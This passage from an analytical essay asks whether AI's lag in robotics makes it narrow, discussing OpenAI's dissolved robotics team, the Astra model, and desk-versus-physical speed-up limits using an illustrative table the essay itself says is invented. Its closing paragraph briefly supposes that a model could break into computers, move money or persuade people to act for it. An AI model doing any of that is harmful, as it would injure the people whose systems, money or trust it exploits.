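OpenAI changed its organisation to match in November, when it disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into other groups (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). The company had previously favoured models that represent the physical world, such as video generators, but changed its approach after seeing what its general models could do. The decision is only weak evidence that the approach works, because OpenAI also had financial reasons to simplify. 宋 reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and preparations for a possible stock market listing.

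AI agents still use specialised parts for physical tasks. In September, Astra did much better with multi-fingered hands when it shared control with π0.5, and humanoids rely on trained controllers to stay upright. This doesn't by itself show that the AI is narrow, because people have specialised parts too. For example, the spinal cord pulls a hand away from a hot pan before the brain has registered the pain.

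An AI system is narrow in an important sense if engineers must build a new component for each physical job, but not if it can build its own. The evidence that systems can do this is promising but incomplete. In July, Claude models wrote programs that balanced a simulated four-legged robot but never found a way to make a humanoid stand up. In November, Google's Argon built simulated scenes in which a separate robot policy could practise. A long list of physical jobs that always required a hand-built component would support sceptics who consider AI narrow.

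### One more specialism?

Sceptics can accept all these results and still call AI narrow. They can argue that because developers trained the newest models on robots, robot control is just one more speciality alongside chess, coding and law.

OpenAI had the means to do this. It began building a robot data lab in San Francisco in February 2025, and by early 2026 about 100 people worked there in three shifts, according to 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). Nobody outside the company knows whether any of the lab's recordings went into Astra, but general training still looks like the better explanation for most of its skill in September.

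If OpenAI turned out to have trained Astra heavily on robots, Astra's success would no longer be good evidence of transfer. It would still be evidence of broader coverage, because a model that can do more is broader however it learned. Under the mechanism reading, the evidence for breadth would be stronger than for transfer but weaker than for coverage, because one network would hold the new skill without a separate part, but engineers would have had to supply the data.

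A person who takes driving lessons is no narrower afterwards, so training for a job doesn't in itself make the resulting skill narrow. The amount of training matters more. In April 2026, Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that Generalist AI's GEN-1 model could adapt to a new task with about one hour of data from the robot, and that it succeeded 99% of the time at certain tasks. An hour is not much, although the model had already trained on half a million hours of manipulation. The sceptics are right to call the result a bundle of specialities if every job needs another huge dataset, but if the training needed for each new job keeps shrinking, the model is building on what it knows.

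Their argument also has to allow for some result that would prove it wrong. If every new ability counts as another speciality, no machine or educated person could ever be general. A fair test would give people and a model the same unfamiliar tool, absent from any training data, and compare how quickly each learned to use it. The comparisons of SIMA 2 and π0.7 with people covered only first attempts, so they don't settle this.

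### What a physical lag would limit

A system's label matters less in practice than what it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their AGI score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) argues that poor physical skill would limit AI very little. It proposes a "Helen-Hawking" model of AGI, named after Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking, with human-level thinking but without human-level senses or dexterity. Such a system would use tools and work through a screen, keyboard and mouse. AI agents can already do much of this. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task.

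Software can also do physical work through people and machines. The Donders Institute's *But aren’t the Chatbots already embodied?* argues that chatbots act through the bodies of the people who use them. A model could talk a technician through a repair or hire a contractor by email. Many machines already take their instructions from a computer. A 3D printer or a computer-controlled milling machine makes accurate parts from a digital file, and its engineers have already solved the problem of precise movement.

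O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, presents the opposing view. He cites MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake, who has noted that robotics companies working on factory floors gather data about each site that general datasets can't reproduce. O’Shei accepts that a model in a distant data centre may suit high-level planning, but he thinks delays and lost connections make it unacceptable for controlling industrial robots from moment to moment.

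The physical part of a job also limits how much faster AI can make the whole. If a fraction f of the work is done at a desk and AI makes that part s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The shares of desk work in this table are invented.

| Work | Desk share | Speed-up if desk work is 10 times faster | Speed-up if desk work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
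| Accounting | 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| A laboratory project | 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Plumbing | 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

An AI that acts through people still faces this limit, because a technician following a chatbot's instructions works at human speed and has to be paid. Better planning can reduce physical work, for example by ruling out experiments that would fail. But as long as robots remain clumsy, plumbing, nursing and much of laboratory science will depend on how many skilled people are available.

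The lag in physical skill offers only limited protection against harm. A model with poor control of a robot arm would have trouble building a weapon alone, but it doesn't need hands to break into a computer, move money or persuade someone to act for it. Astra struggled with RoboCurve's puzzle piece in the same month that, according to OpenAI, it scored 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench.
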